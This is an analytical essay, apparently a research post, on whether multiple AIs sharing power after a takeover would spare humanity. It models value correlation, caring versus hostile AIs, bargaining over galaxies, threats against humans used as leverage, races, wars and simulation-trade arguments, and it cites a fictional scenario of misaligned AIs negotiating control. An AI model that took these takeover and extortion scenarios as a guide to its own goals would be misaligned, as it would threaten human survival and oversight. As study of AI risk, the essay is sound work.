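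Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on the same ten scales as about 95,000 people's responses to the World Values Survey, an international poll. People varied widely on these scales, while the advanced models clustered at the edge of the human range or beyond it. Among these models, the closed commercial ones were more tightly clustered than the open ones. Different values still stood out in different models, such as universalism in Gemini 2.5 Pro, stimulation in GPT-4.1 and achievement in Claude Opus 4.6.

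Zhang and colleagues attribute the bunching to current training practices, which aim to make models stable and controllable. This makes it hard to extend their result to a takeover. An AI that has seized power is by definition one whose training didn't work as its developer intended, and there may be many more ways for training to fail than to succeed. AIs that look alike because they have all learned to give the approved answers could still have quite different values.

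Other studies find larger differences. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 physicians the same 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. The researchers worked out how much weight each model or physician gave to the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. The models' priorities varied substantially, and most fell within the range of the physicians'. Each model usually gave the same recommendation nine or ten times out of ten, so the differences between models weren't just noise.

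This is good evidence that models from different developers can have different values, but all four principles are ways of caring about people. Twelve doctors can disagree about involuntary treatment while all wanting the patient to live. The many-AIs argument depends on variation in whether an AI cares about people at all, and that variation could be missing even if models differ a lot in how they care.

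Developers' choices clearly affect how their models behave. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested one leading model from each of six developers on identical prompts, some of which steered the model toward behavior that conflicted with its training. When steered this way, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 items. The other five models never did so in 500 attempts. This suggests that a single company's decision can give its model a trait that all the others lack. The argument depends on such differences. But this trait is a style of response, which a developer can train much more directly than concern for people that lasts through a takeover.

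*Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer to measuring motives. It tested models on practical questions whose answers are hard to check, and found that the models' own values influenced the information they gave. The models favored morally good outcomes, certain human leisure activities and the company that had developed them, often to very different degrees. Models from different companies can share a preference for their own developer and still favor different people. If that preference survived a takeover, an AI might care about its developer's few thousand employees and not about humanity, but preserving those employees would be enough to prevent human extinction.

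### What models' mistakes can tell us

More researchers have studied whether models make the same mistakes than whether they have the same values. Mistakes are only an indirect guide to values, but we can use them to roughly test the formula. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the rankings were independent, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews from $n$ firms would be $(1-0.25)^n$. With twenty firms, that is 0.3 percent, but when the firms used randomly chosen models, around 20 percent of applicants got no interviews.

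So twenty models gave applicants about as many chances as five or six independent firms would have. If every firm had used the same model, three quarters of applicants would have had no interviews. The models probably agreed partly because some applicants are a poor fit for the job. If caring were similarly correlated, and twenty AIs each had a 20 percent chance of caring, the chance that at least one cared would be roughly 70 percent, compared with 99 percent if they were independent. We have no particular reason to think that concern for humans varies between AIs the way résumé scores do, but the example shows that models can be strongly correlated and still give people much better odds than one model would.

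Other measurements of similarity are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Even unrelated forecasts can produce correlations this high, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. For example, if two forecasters pick their probabilities at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and half the events occur, their errors will have a correlation of 0.8.

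*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models agree "too much" only relative to an assumption about how much independent models would agree. The result also depends on which models and questions researchers include. The survival argument is about the models that would hold power and whether they would spare people if doing so took few resources, and nobody has data on those models or that question.

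The choice of comparison matters for creative writing too. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues called language models an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because 25 models asked for a metaphor about time seemed to produce only two ideas, a river and a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 750 responses. About 80 percent compared time to a river, and the rest included many less common ideas, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle.

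Jiang and colleagues had also counted two responses as converging if they scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two responses to a prompt expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study did so two or three times as often, so some real similarity remained. Schaeffer and colleagues say the published evidence doesn't establish that the hivemind exists, but they don't claim to know whether it does.

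A pattern of one dominant answer and many rare ones would be encouraging if it also held for values, because nineteen indifferent AIs wouldn't matter much if the twentieth cared about humans. In the metaphor experiment, though, most of the rare answers came from five models that tended to list several metaphors. Among responses that gave only one, 85 percent used the river.

AIs that start out alike might still end up with different values. Habryka thinks that concepts like kindness change chaotically and differently in each mind, so small initial differences could lead to very different conclusions. That would make the AIs' eventual values more independent than current tests suggest, giving humans more separate chances that some AI cares about them. But he also doubts that kindness toward living people would survive reflection, so on his view each chance would be smaller.

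### Many preferences inside one mind

Christiano's argument that a mind with many loosely related drives is likely to have some kindness is the same calculation applied to a single AI. Suppose an AI has 100 unrelated drives and each has a 1 percent chance of involving concern for weaker creatures. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.99^{100},$$

or about 63 percent. If the AI divided its resources equally among its drives, one kind drive would get a hundredth of everything, ten million times as much as the billionth that might keep Earth livable.

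Christiano suggests thinking of such a mind as an economy of smaller agents and asking what fraction of them are kind. The less correlated the agents' preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a tiny fraction are kind. So his argument also depends on independence, since a hundred agents may provide only one or two independent chances of kindness if one training process has shaped them all to serve the same end. It also depends on how the agents reach decisions, because a kind agent can save people if it has its own budget but not if it has to outvote the other 99.

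If Christiano is right, having many AIs helps less. A single AI with a hundred drives would already contain most of the variety that humans need, so $p$ would be high from the start. He also points out that if kindness comes from many separate causes that add up, their effects tend to average out across minds. AIs would then be fairly similar in how kind they are, so either most would spare people or most would not.

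The number of AIs should matter more if each has one dominant goal. A population of simple minds might have as wide a variety of goals as one complicated mind. But a simple mind is less likely to care about people, and if the chance for each is one in a thousand, it takes almost 700 independent AIs to have an even chance that at least one cares. It's hard to imagine that many separate powers emerging from a handful of companies, unless individual copies of a model develop goals of their own.

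### Whether value fragility undermines the argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has considered a closely related question about value fragility, the idea that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimizes very hard will usually be worth little to the other. He asks whether this is still true if the future belongs to many agents with different values, none of whom shares yours. Carlsmith says he doesn't see a very strong story about why a mixture would be better than a single winner, though many people seem to feel that it must be.

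As an illustration, he says that someone unhappy with a universe full of paperclips probably wouldn't be much happier if a dozen AIs divided it up and filled their shares with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks.

Carlsmith considers whether one of the many AIs might have exactly your values, but thinks this is still quite unlikely. He adds that an AI with complicated values, or one that values many things, doesn't help unless your values are among them. Here $p$ is so small that no realistic $n$ would make a match likely. If each AI had a one in a million chance of matching human values exactly, the chance that at least one of twenty did would be about one in 50,000.

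Carlsmith's discussion doesn't support the many-AIs argument, but it doesn't refute it either, because human survival requires much less of an AI than a good future does. An AI that is obsessed with thumbtacks and slightly reluctant to kill people has nothing like human values, and Carlsmith would presumably consider a galaxy it controlled worthless, but it might still leave Earth alone. Human survival needs only a small amount of resources and one fairly simple preference, which many possible minds could have.

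The size of $p$ is uncertain, because caring may be fragile too. If Soares is right that most ways of caring about weak creatures would leave us no better off, then in estimating $p$ we can count only the AIs whose positive attitude toward people would leave people alive if a superintelligence acted on it.

Carlsmith thinks the paperclip image may exaggerate how far off an AI's values would be. He suggests imagining an AI that is trying to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of what those words mean. It's less clear how hard such an AI would have to pursue its goals before its behavior became very different from what people want. AIs like this would have a good chance of caring about humans in some form. But they'd probably all have learned their slightly wrong ideas from similar training, so adding a second one might do little to raise the chance that at least one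 cares.

### More AIs also means more chances of a hostile one

The formula works for any trait, including unwelcome ones. Suppose each AI has a 5 percent chance of actively wanting humans dead, as opposed to not minding if they die. Twenty independent AIs then give a chance of

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

that at least one does. An AI wouldn't need to hate people to be in this group. It could be afraid that they will build another rival, or have plans for Earth that leave no room for them.

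The 5 percent figure is only an illustration. Christiano sets hostile motives aside when he argues for slight kindness, so we can't use his argument to estimate how common they are. The evidence from current models is thin. Mazeika and colleagues report that some models have preferences that conflict with the interests of particular individuals, which is much weaker than wanting everyone dead.

We can combine the two chances. Suppose each AI has a 20 percent chance of caring, a 5 percent chance of being hostile and a 75 percent chance of being indifferent, independently of the others. The probability that at least one cares and none is hostile is

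$$0.95^n-0.75^n.$$

| Number of AIs | At least one cares | At least one is hostile | At least one cares and none is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 54% |
| 7 | 79% | 30% | 56% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 36% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 92% | 8% |

If a single hostile AI is enough to kill everyone, humans do best with about seven AIs and are worse off with fifty than with one. The best number depends on the chances we assume, but as long as each AI has some independent chance of being hostile, adding more AIs eventually makes things worse.

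Shared causes limit this danger just as they limit the benefit. If there's a 10 percent chance that training produces any hostility at all, and each AI then has an even chance of being hostile, a single AI still has a 5 percent chance of being hostile. But the chance that at least one is hostile can't exceed 10 percent, however many AIs there are. The best case for humans would therefore be AIs that vary a lot in whether they care about people but very little in whether they want them dead.

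The last column of the table also assumes that caring AIs can do nothing about a hostile one. With twenty AIs, both kinds are present in 63 percent of cases, and humans might survive in many of those if the caring AIs can stop the hostile one or make a deal with it.

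## How an AI that cares could pay or guard against the others

A single AI in charge of everything can keep people alive by restraining itself. If twenty AIs share power, one indifferent AI can kill people the other nineteen would spare, for example as a side effect of building factories. An AI that cares about people therefore has to pay, persuade or deter the others as well as restrain itself.

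Suppose for now that AIs can make unbreakable agreements and that none of them is racing to outgrow the others. Even under these optimistic assumptions, a deal to spare people can fail.

### Why one AI can ruin Earth for everyone

Waste heat spreads through the whole atmosphere, so enough of it will kill people no matter whose machines produce it. Suppose twenty AIs have equal amounts of industry on Earth and each doubles its energy use every year. If nineteen stop growing to protect people and one continues, the planet still gets too hot. The nineteen delay this by only about four years, which is how long one AI takes to grow as large as twenty. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the result depends on whoever cooperates least.

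If people stay on Earth's surface, every AI has to limit its industry for as long as they live there. Moving people into shelters requires less of the other AIs. One AI can build the shelters with its own resources, and the rest only have to wait the weeks it takes to move everyone, then leave the shelters alone. Uploading people requires even less, since the AI could store eight billion scanned minds in a small space or send them out of the solar system.

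### A price that suits everyone

Suppose the other AIs would lose a billionth of all reachable resources by sparing Earth. This is a cautious figure, equivalent to a delay of about five years. With 20 billion reachable galaxies, a billionth is 20 galaxies. Suppose also that the AI that cares would give up as much as a millionth of all resources, or 20,000 galaxies, to have people left alone. Then any transfer between 20 and 20,000 galaxies makes both sides better off. If they split the gain equally, the AI that cares gives the others about 10,000 galaxies, some 500 times what they gave up.

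A small minority of AIs that care about people might be able to protect them from a large indifferent majority by offering galaxies in exchange for leaving people alone. This could work even if the indifferent AIs never come to think people matter, as long as they want the galaxies more than the few years of faster growth they would give up.

An impatient AI that discounts the future by 1 percent a year places almost no value on a galaxy it can't reach for a billion years, so the caring AI would have to compensate it with factories and energy now. That could take a lot of both, since an impatient AI loses far more from a month's delay than a patient one does. But the impatient AI would give up its claims to distant galaxies for almost nothing, and a patient AI could acquire them as part of the same deal.

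The caring AI could also make it easier for the others to spare humans by doing some of the work itself. It could use its own resources to build the others' factories on the moon or Mercury, or move people to shelters more quickly. If the others worry that humans will build another superintelligence, it could offer to police the humans. It would probably persuade the others mostly through offers like these, because an AI that is indifferent to people has no reason to respond to an appeal on their behalf.

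### How sharing power dilutes concern

An AI that owns everything can spare Earth by giving up a billionth of what it has. An AI that owns only a hundredth of everything has to cover the same billionth from a much smaller budget. Let $h$ be the fraction of all resources that the caring AI holds, and $c$ the fraction that everyone together would lose by sparing people. If the caring AI makes up everyone else's loss and also bears its own, it gives up $c$ in total. Its caring share $s$ therefore has to satisfy

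$$s > \frac{c}{h}.$$

If $c$ is a billionth and $h$ is a hundredth, the AI has to give up a ten-millionth of its own resources, a hundred times the fraction a sole ruler would have to give up. The table also gives figures for shelters, where the loss comes from a one-month pause.

| Share of all resources the caring AI holds | Caring share needed for a livable Earth | Caring share needed for shelters |
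|---|---|---|
| everything | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 60 billion |
| a fifth | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 12 billion |
| a hundredth | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 600 million |
| a millionth | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 |

These are the smallest offers the others might accept. To offer the full 20,000 galaxies, an AI with a hundredth of all resources would need to care enough about humans to give up one 10,000th of what it has.

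Whether dilution matters much depends on how concern for humans varies among AIs. An AI with a caring share of a millionth, which is less than Christiano credits humans with, could spare Earth as long as it held at least a thousandth of all resources. An AI that cares only just enough to spare people when it rules alone couldn't do so if it shared control with any other AI.

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt guesses at an 85 percent chance that the AIs in power would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive, and a 30 percent chance that the motivation would exceed a thousandth of their resources. Suppose that "slight" means a billionth, and that the chance falls by the same amount with each tenfold increase between those two shares. If keeping people alive took a ten-millionth instead of a billionth, the chance that an AI cares enough would fall from 85 to roughly 67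 percent. With a second AI of the same size and its own independent chance of caring, there would be a roughly 89 percent chance that at least one cares enough. If both AIs' attitudes come from the same training, the second adds little and the loss from dilution remains.

AIs that care can also pool their money. The amount they can pay together then depends on how much they hold in total and the share they would give, not on how many of them there are. Ten AIs with a hundredth each can pay as much as one AI with a tenth, if they all contribute.

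### Holding out for more

The deal protects people only if every AI that could ruin Earth accepts it, so each has a reason to refuse until the others have signed. Suppose the caring AI, still willing to spend 20,000 galaxies, faces nineteen others and signs them up one at a time for 500 galaxies each. After eighteen signatures it has spent 9,000 galaxies and people are no safer than before. The nineteenth signature would save them, so it's worth the full 20,000 to the caring AI, whatever it has already spent. If the last AI asks for 19,000, the total comes to 28,000, which is more than Earth was worth to the caring AI. An AI that foresees this may never make the first deal. Developers buying up land for a new road have the same problem with the last homeowner.

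A better plan is to make a single offer of 500 galaxies to each of the nineteen AIs, which takes effect only if they all sign by a certain date. Each AI's share of the loss from sparing Earth is about one galaxy, so it would be choosing between 500 galaxies and one. That should be an easy choice, but only if the AI believes the offer is final, because it will refuse if it expects a better one after the deadline.

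The caring AI could bind itself never to raise its offer, but a rival that acts sooner could bind itself never to accept less than 10,000. The deal could survive one such rival. If two rivals each committed to demanding 15,000, their combined demand of 30,000 would make the deal fail, even though everyone would have gained from it. Unbreakable commitments make a deal possible in the first place, but they also let rivals lock in demands that ruin it.

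Some AIs may refuse the offer for non-strategic reasons. If Christiano's AI that wants Earth for a datacenter would give up 30,000 galaxies for the site, the AI that cares can't outbid it and has to settle for shelters. The more AIs there are, the more likely one of them is to have a plan like this. If each of nineteen AIs independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting, the chance that all of them accept is 83 percent. At 95 percent each, it falls to 38 percent.

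### Waiting for someone else to pay

Several caring AIs can do worse than one if each hopes that another will pay. Suppose there are $n$ of them, each values human survival at $b$, and any of them could pay the whole price $P$. An AI that pays ends up with $b-P$. One that waits gets $b$ if anyone else pays, and nothing if nobody does. If they can't coordinate and each waits with probability $w$, paying and waiting are equally attractive when

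$$b-P=b\left(1-w^{\,n-1}\right).$$

This gives $w^{\,n-1}=P/b$, so the chance that all of them wait and people die is

$$w^{\,n}=\left(\frac{P}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

If the price is half of what human survival is worth to each AI, the chance that nobody pays is 25 percent with two caring AIs, 42 percent with five and 48 percent with twenty. The chance rises with more caring AIs because each relies more on the others to pay. But if the price is a thousandth of the value, the chance stays below a tenth of a percent however many AIs care. Free riding is therefore mainly a danger when holdouts or dilution have already pushed the price close to the most that a caring AI would give.

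AIs that can make binding agreements have a simple remedy. Each can promise to pay its share if the others do. This only works if they know which AIs care about humans. An AI that cares can pretend to be indifferent, which lets it avoid contributing and collect its 500 galaxies for sparing people it wanted to survive anyway. If enough of the caring AIs pretend, none will be left to offer the payment.

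### When AIs care in different ways

AIs that care about people may disagree about what should happen to humanity, and there is only one Earth. Soares compares such AIs to people who want to preserve nature but might well make deep changes to it, such as ending the suffering of wild animals or adjusting the landscape to their own taste. An AI that treated us this way would change us so much that what remained would only resemble humanity.

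Suppose one AI wants to leave people free on Earth and would pay 20,000 galaxies for this. A second AI is fond of humans but wants to replace them with an improved version, and would pay 10,000. The first AI now has to offer more than 10,000 galaxies, when without the second it could have started at 20. If the second AI were rich enough to outbid the first, people would lose Earth. So an extra AI that cares about people in the wrong way can be more dangerous than an indifferent one, which would have accepted payment to leave them alone.

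An AI that wants to preserve humans and one that wants to improve them might find a compromise. Copying records of what humans are like takes almost no resources, so the second AI could use a copy to make improved humans around another star. This works unless it wants Earth itself or wants to improve the humans who already exist.

A dispute about what counts as saving someone would be harder to settle. One AI might want to upload everyone to a far more comfortable life, while another thinks uploading would kill them. People could choose for themselves if both AIs agreed to let them, though an AI much more persuasive than we are might strongly influence their choice.

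### Threatening people to get paid

So far the caring AI has been paying others for growth they give up. But if it will pay 20,000 galaxies for people's lives, its rivals have a reason to threaten those lives even when they would gain nothing by ending them. Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to want to actively kill people, but he sees threats as one of the few reasons they might. An AI might harm people to carry out its own threat, or because another party is paying it to. He expects the results would probably be worse than death.

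The more an AI cares about human survival, the more its rivals can extract from it through threats. An AI that would give up a millionth of everything for human survival can lose up to 20,000 galaxies this way, and one that would give up a thousandth can lose up to 20 million.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes such a bargain. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have built up conventional and biological weapons but estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. They contact a third AI, Elara-3, which is aligned with its American developers, and offer to leave Earth to it in exchange for a share of space. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps a quarter for the United States and its allies.

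The two misaligned AIs would probably have lost a war. They get three quarters of space anyway because they know Elara-3 hates the death and destruction a war would bring and would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. They care little about Earth, so they give up little by leaving it alone.

Three quarters of space is 750 million times the billionth that an indifferent AI might give up to spare Earth. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Elara-3 is trading for peace as well as Earth, it cares about people far more than a typical misaligned AI would, and no AI takeover has happened in the story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, finds the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but says that similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The story can't show how likely such a deal is, but it does illustrate how the amount a caring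 AI gives up can depend on what it fears losing, with little relation to what the others give up.

An AI that cares about humans could refuse to give in to any threat. If its rivals know this, they have nothing to gain by threatening it. But they might doubt or test this policy, and an indifferent AI loses almost nothing by killing people to protect its reputation for keeping its word. The AIs could also agree to ban threats against humans, but threats would be hard to define. An AI could start building factories on Earth that it doesn't need, just to be paid to stop, and this would look the same as ordinary industry.

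### Guarding Earth by force

An AI that can't pay the others to leave humans alone might try to protect humans by force. How much power it needs depends on whether attack or defense is easier, and on what it's trying to protect.

Take shelters first. Suppose a defender can hold off an attacker with $k$ times its own power. An AI with a fraction $h$ of all military power can then protect the shelters, even if every other AI joins the attack, as long as $hk > 1-h$, or

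$$h>\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

If defenders have a threefold advantage, an AI that cares about people needs a quarter of all power to protect them against all the other AIs combined. If the advantage is tenfold, it needs a little over 9 percent. In practice it might need much less, since AIs that don't care about people have no reason to join forces to attack them.

Protecting a livable Earth is different, because a fortress doesn't keep out heat. The caring AI would have to shut down other AIs' factories, which makes it the attacker, and the advantage of defense now belongs to the factories' owners. To overcome all of them together, it needs

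$$h>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

| Advantage of defense | Power needed to protect shelters | Power needed to stop all the others' industry |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| threefold | 25% | 75% |
| tenfold | 9% | 91% |

A caring minority of AIs would probably struggle to keep Earth livable by force. Several AIs are most likely to survive and share power if defense is easy, but easy defense would also prevent any minority from shutting down the others' industry. An AI strong enough to do that could overrule all the others, so the outcome would no longer be multipolar. If only one AI refused to limit itself, the others could act together against it. With twenty equal AIs and a threefold advantage for defense, it would take more than three of them to stop one.

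The caring AI might not have to defeat the others if it can make them expect to lose as much by ruining Earth as they would gain. A patient AI gains only about a billionth of its resources by not slowing down for people. Even a one in a million chance of losing a thousandth of its resources would cancel that gain, so a fairly weak AI could in principle deter a much stronger one.

A threat works only if the weaker AI is willing to carry it out. If that AI would give up at most a millionth of its resources to save humans, it won't accept even a 1 percent chance of losing everything in a war over them, and its rivals can work this out too. Such a war could also kill many of the humans the AI wants to save. Threats of smaller punishments, such as refusing to trade or sabotaging a single factory, are more believable.

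### Payment by people or by outsiders

People may sometimes be able to protect themselves if they have something to offer. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models several AIs that each control a territory and can take whatever the humans there produce. If people can move part of their production to a rival's territory, an AI that takes everything this year has less to take later. Suppose that taking everything brings in 10 units this year and 2 in each later year, while taking a moderate amount brings in 6 every year. The AI will take the moderate amount if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. Competition between the AIs can therefore protect people in this model, but only while people make something the AIs want. If an AI needs nothing from people, Thompson suggests, humanity might pay it to limit the damage it causes. After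 a takeover, people would have little to pay with, so an AI that cared about them would have to pay on their behalf.

Another party could also compensate an AI for preserving humans. Greenblatt, whose case for AIs sparing people is about 60 percent trade and 40 percent kindness, thinks each is more likely than not to provide enough motivation. The simplest kind of trade is with aliens that an AI meets later and that would give it something in exchange for living humans. A stranger kind is acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict that the other will do the same.

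*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) works out the details of a plan like Christiano's. Humans who kept control of their AIs, perhaps in another branch of quantum reality, would test simulated AIs. If a simulated AI took over and permanently left its humans alone, the humans running the test would give it ten real planets.

Matolcsi treats sparing people as the loss of one planet, which the simulators would reward with ten. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should then spare people if it thinks the chance that it's in such a simulation is above one in eleven. But if sparing them delays the AI by a year, it loses three or four galaxies, and ten planets wouldn't make up for that. The simulators could offer 40 galaxies instead, which is still only about two billionths of the reachable universe for each AI they reward. They could also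 vary the reward according to how the AI treats people. Matolcsi would give the full ten planets for leaving people free on Earth, less if the AI killed some of them while taking over, and only two if it killed everyone and ran them as uploads.

Soares has several doubts about such trades. He thinks that whether humans keep control of AI may be almost settled already, which would make the branches where they succeed extremely rare. If success were as unlikely as 75 coin flips all landing heads, the survivors could secure barely one star for humans in the other branches, even by giving up everything they had. Matolcsi answers that the odds needn't be counted from today, since history could have gone differently at any point in the last 200 years. Soares also doubts that survivors could guess what an unknown AI wants, and Matolcsi replies that they can watch it in the simulation. Finally, Soares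 suspects that survivors would find better uses for their resources. Matolcsi has the stronger argument on this point, because only a few people would have to contribute, and he promises to be one of them.

In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares grants that sales of stored minds to aliens are plausible. He is more skeptical of a related theory, which holds that an agent should help distant strangers because its choice is evidence about what they will choose. He says this theory has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

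If several AIs share power, it might be enough for one of them to take these possibilities seriously. It would then act like an AI that cares, and pay or restrain the others in the hope of being repaid. But every AI on Earth would have much the same evidence about aliens and simulations, so they may well all reach the same conclusion. If so, having more AIs adds little to the part of the case for sparing people that rests on trade with outsiders, which Greenblatt thinks is more than half of it.

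## What races and wars among AIs do to the cost of sparing humans

If every AI stops for a month so that people can reach safety, each loses about one part in 60 billion of what it could eventually own, so an AI that cares about humans could compensate its rivals for waiting. But if only one AI stops while the others keep growing, it permanently loses part of its share of everything to them.

Christiano thinks a powerful AI could spare humans with little sacrifice, but he considered conflict between such AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than AIs not caring about people at all. He wrote in 2023 that going a couple of days faster barely increases what society as a whole gets in the long run, but can give one party a much larger share of the total. An AI fighting a war might also seize things that people need to stay alive.

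### What a pause costs in a race

In a simple case, two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month. When the race ends, perhaps because they have claimed everything within reach, their shares become permanent. If one of them pauses for a month, early or late, it will be half the size of its rival for the rest of the race and end up with a third of everything instead of half.

For $n$ equal AIs with a doubling time of $D$, an AI that pauses for a time $t$ shrinks relative to each rival by a factor of $g=2^{-t/D}$. The fraction of its own share that it loses is

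$$\frac{(n-1)(1-g)}{n-1+g}.$$

The table applies this to AIs that double every month. The column for an AI without rivals uses Ord's rate of loss, one part in 5 billion a year.

| Length of pause | Loss with no rivals | Loss with one equal rival | Loss with nine equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| an hour | 1 in 44 trillion | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| a day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| a week | 1 in 260 billion | 8% | 14% |
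| a month | 1 in 60 billion | 33% | 47% |
| a year | 1 in 5 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An AI with one equal rival loses 20 billion times as much from a month's pause as a sole ruler would. It gives up a sixth of all resources, nearly all of which goes to its rival. With more rivals, an AI that pauses for a month loses a larger fraction of its share, but never more than half.

An AI that would give up a millionth of its resources for people would wait about 5,000 years for them if it ruled alone, but only about seven seconds if it had one equal rival.

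These numbers depend heavily on how fast the AIs grow. If they double every year instead of every month, an AI with one equal rival loses about 3 percent of its share by pausing for a month. That's still more than a billion times what it would lose without a rival.

### Why two caring AIs might still race

Even if both AIs care about people, that might not be enough to save them. Suppose people survive only if both AIs pause for a month, and each AI would give up a tenth of its resources to save them. Let 1 be the value of what each AI would own if neither paused, so that human survival is worth another 0.1 to each. The first AI then faces these results.

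| | The second AI pauses | The second AI continues |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI pauses | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| The first AI continues | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The two AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. So both continue, all humans die, and each AI ends up with 1.00 instead of the 1.10 it would have had if both had cooperated.

An AI with no rivals might need only a billionth of everything to preserve humans, and a tenth is a hundred million times as much. Each AI would have to value human survival at more than a third of what it owns to be willing to pause even when the other AI does. So the argument that one caring AI is enough can fail even when every AI cares about human survival.

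Greenblatt accepts that a race could make AIs' slight concern for humans useless, but only if the AIs can't coordinate effectively and keeping people alive would take a substantial fraction of the resources of any single AI that tried it. If the AIs can coordinate, they can all pause and keep their shares, and if one AI can save people by itself with a small fraction of its resources, it doesn't need the others to pause.

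### How much saving people would slow an AI

A month's pause probably overstates the delay for an AI that only wants to build shelters. It could use part of its industry to build them while the rest keeps growing. In the simplest model, where growth depends on how much output an AI reinvests, diverting 1 percent of its industry for a month sets it back by about seven hours.

We can roughly estimate how much an AI would lose by building the shelters. Balbi and Lingam's equation implies that Earth warms by about 6 °C when industry uses about 500 times as much energy as people use today. Two equal AIs would by then each use about 250 times today's energy. If building shelters for everyone took as much energy as the whole human economy now uses in a year, one of the AIs could build them with about a day and a half of its output. In a race with monthly doublings, it would lose about 1.7 percent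 of its share.

Keeping people alive afterwards would set the AI back only about four more hours over the rest of the race, even if they went on using as much energy as today. That energy would equal 1/250 of what the AI's industry used at first, and half that fraction a month later.

A loss of 1.7 percent is much smaller than a third, but still more than most AIs that care slightly about humans would accept. Greenblatt calls an AI's motivation to spare humans large if the AI would give up more than 0.1 percent of its resources. If industry doubled yearly, the loss from building the shelters would be about 0.14 percent, which is close to his threshold. The loss therefore depends on how fast AIs grow and how elaborate the shelters have to be, and nobody has good estimates of either.

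Moving eight billion people would also take time, even for an AI with plenty of machines. With monthly doublings, Earth goes from 6 °C of warming to losing its water in about three months. Building the same shelters earlier would take a larger share of the AI's output, because its industry would be smaller then. Starting three months earlier would raise the loss from 1.7 percent to about 13 percent.

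Preserving Earth itself is much harder for an AI acting alone. Greenblatt thinks that building in space would probably delay an AI by less than a year. But if a rival doubled every month, an AI that fell a full year behind would be left with about one part in 4,000 of everything. Earth would still overheat, because the rival would have kept its factories there.

Pausing alone wouldn't give people much more time either. If one of two AIs pauses for a month, the heat arrives about twelve days later. If one of ten pauses, it arrives about two days later. An AI that cares about people might reasonably decide that such a pause is pointless and keep racing, in the hope of being rich enough to protect them later. If all the caring AIs reason this way, none slows down.

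### Whether an AI that falls behind stays behind

The race model assumes that an AI never wins back what it loses. This assumption seems most plausible for the matter and energy of the solar system, if whoever arrives first can keep what it takes. If the AIs have already divided the solar system among themselves and respect the division, an AI that pauses reaches its share later but does not lose it.

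A head start might matter little in reaching distant galaxies. On a journey of 10 billion years, a spacecraft that leaves a month late can make up the time by flying faster by one part in 120 billion. Those galaxies may therefore go to whichever AI designs the best spacecraft, rather than the one with the most factories when the race on Earth ends. However, the AI with more factories could do more research or stop its rival from launching anything.

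But even if most resources don't depend on the race, the loss from pausing can be large. Suppose the race between two AIs decides who owns only a thousandth of everything, and they split the rest equally no matter what. An AI that pauses for a month then loses about 0.03 percent of its share, which is 20 million times what a sole ruler would lose by pausing that long. For the loss to fall to a billionth of its share, the race would have to decide who owns almost nothing.

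### When falling behind means defeat

An AI that falls behind might also be conquered by a rival and lose everything. If two equally strong AIs double in strength every month and defenders have a threefold advantage, one could pause its growth for about 48 days before the other could conquer it. With a tenfold advantage, it could pause for more than three months.

If nine equal rivals were willing to attack together, even a tenfold defensive advantage would let the AI pause safely for less than five days. If defense had no advantage, the AI couldn't safely pause at all. Just an extra one in a thousand chance of being conquered means an AI loses, on average, a thousandth of everything it has. That is a million times the billionth of its resources that might keep Earth livable.

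War may be what makes Christiano's couple of days so important. In the race model, falling two days behind costs one of two AIs only 2.3 percent of its share, which hardly gives the other a much larger one. Two days would shift the shares from half each to one third and two thirds only if industry doubled every two days. In a war, a small lead can matter much more. Economists often describe contests between two sides of strength $A$ and $B$ by giving the first a chance of winning of

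$$\frac{A^m}{A^m+B^m},$$

where $m$ measures how decisive a small advantage is. When $m$ is 1, an AI that is two days behind still wins 49 percent of the time. When $m$ is 10, it wins 39 percent of the time, so two days have cost it more than a fifth of its chances.

Nobody knows whether attack or defense would be easier between advanced AIs, and the answer could differ by type of conflict. According to the commentary on AI Futures Project's scenario, a misaligned AI can concentrate on whichever area favors attackers, such as hacking, biology or manipulating people. A defender has to be safe in all of them. If each of those three areas independently had an 80 percent chance of favoring defense, there would be only a 51 percent chance that all three did.

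### Taking what people need

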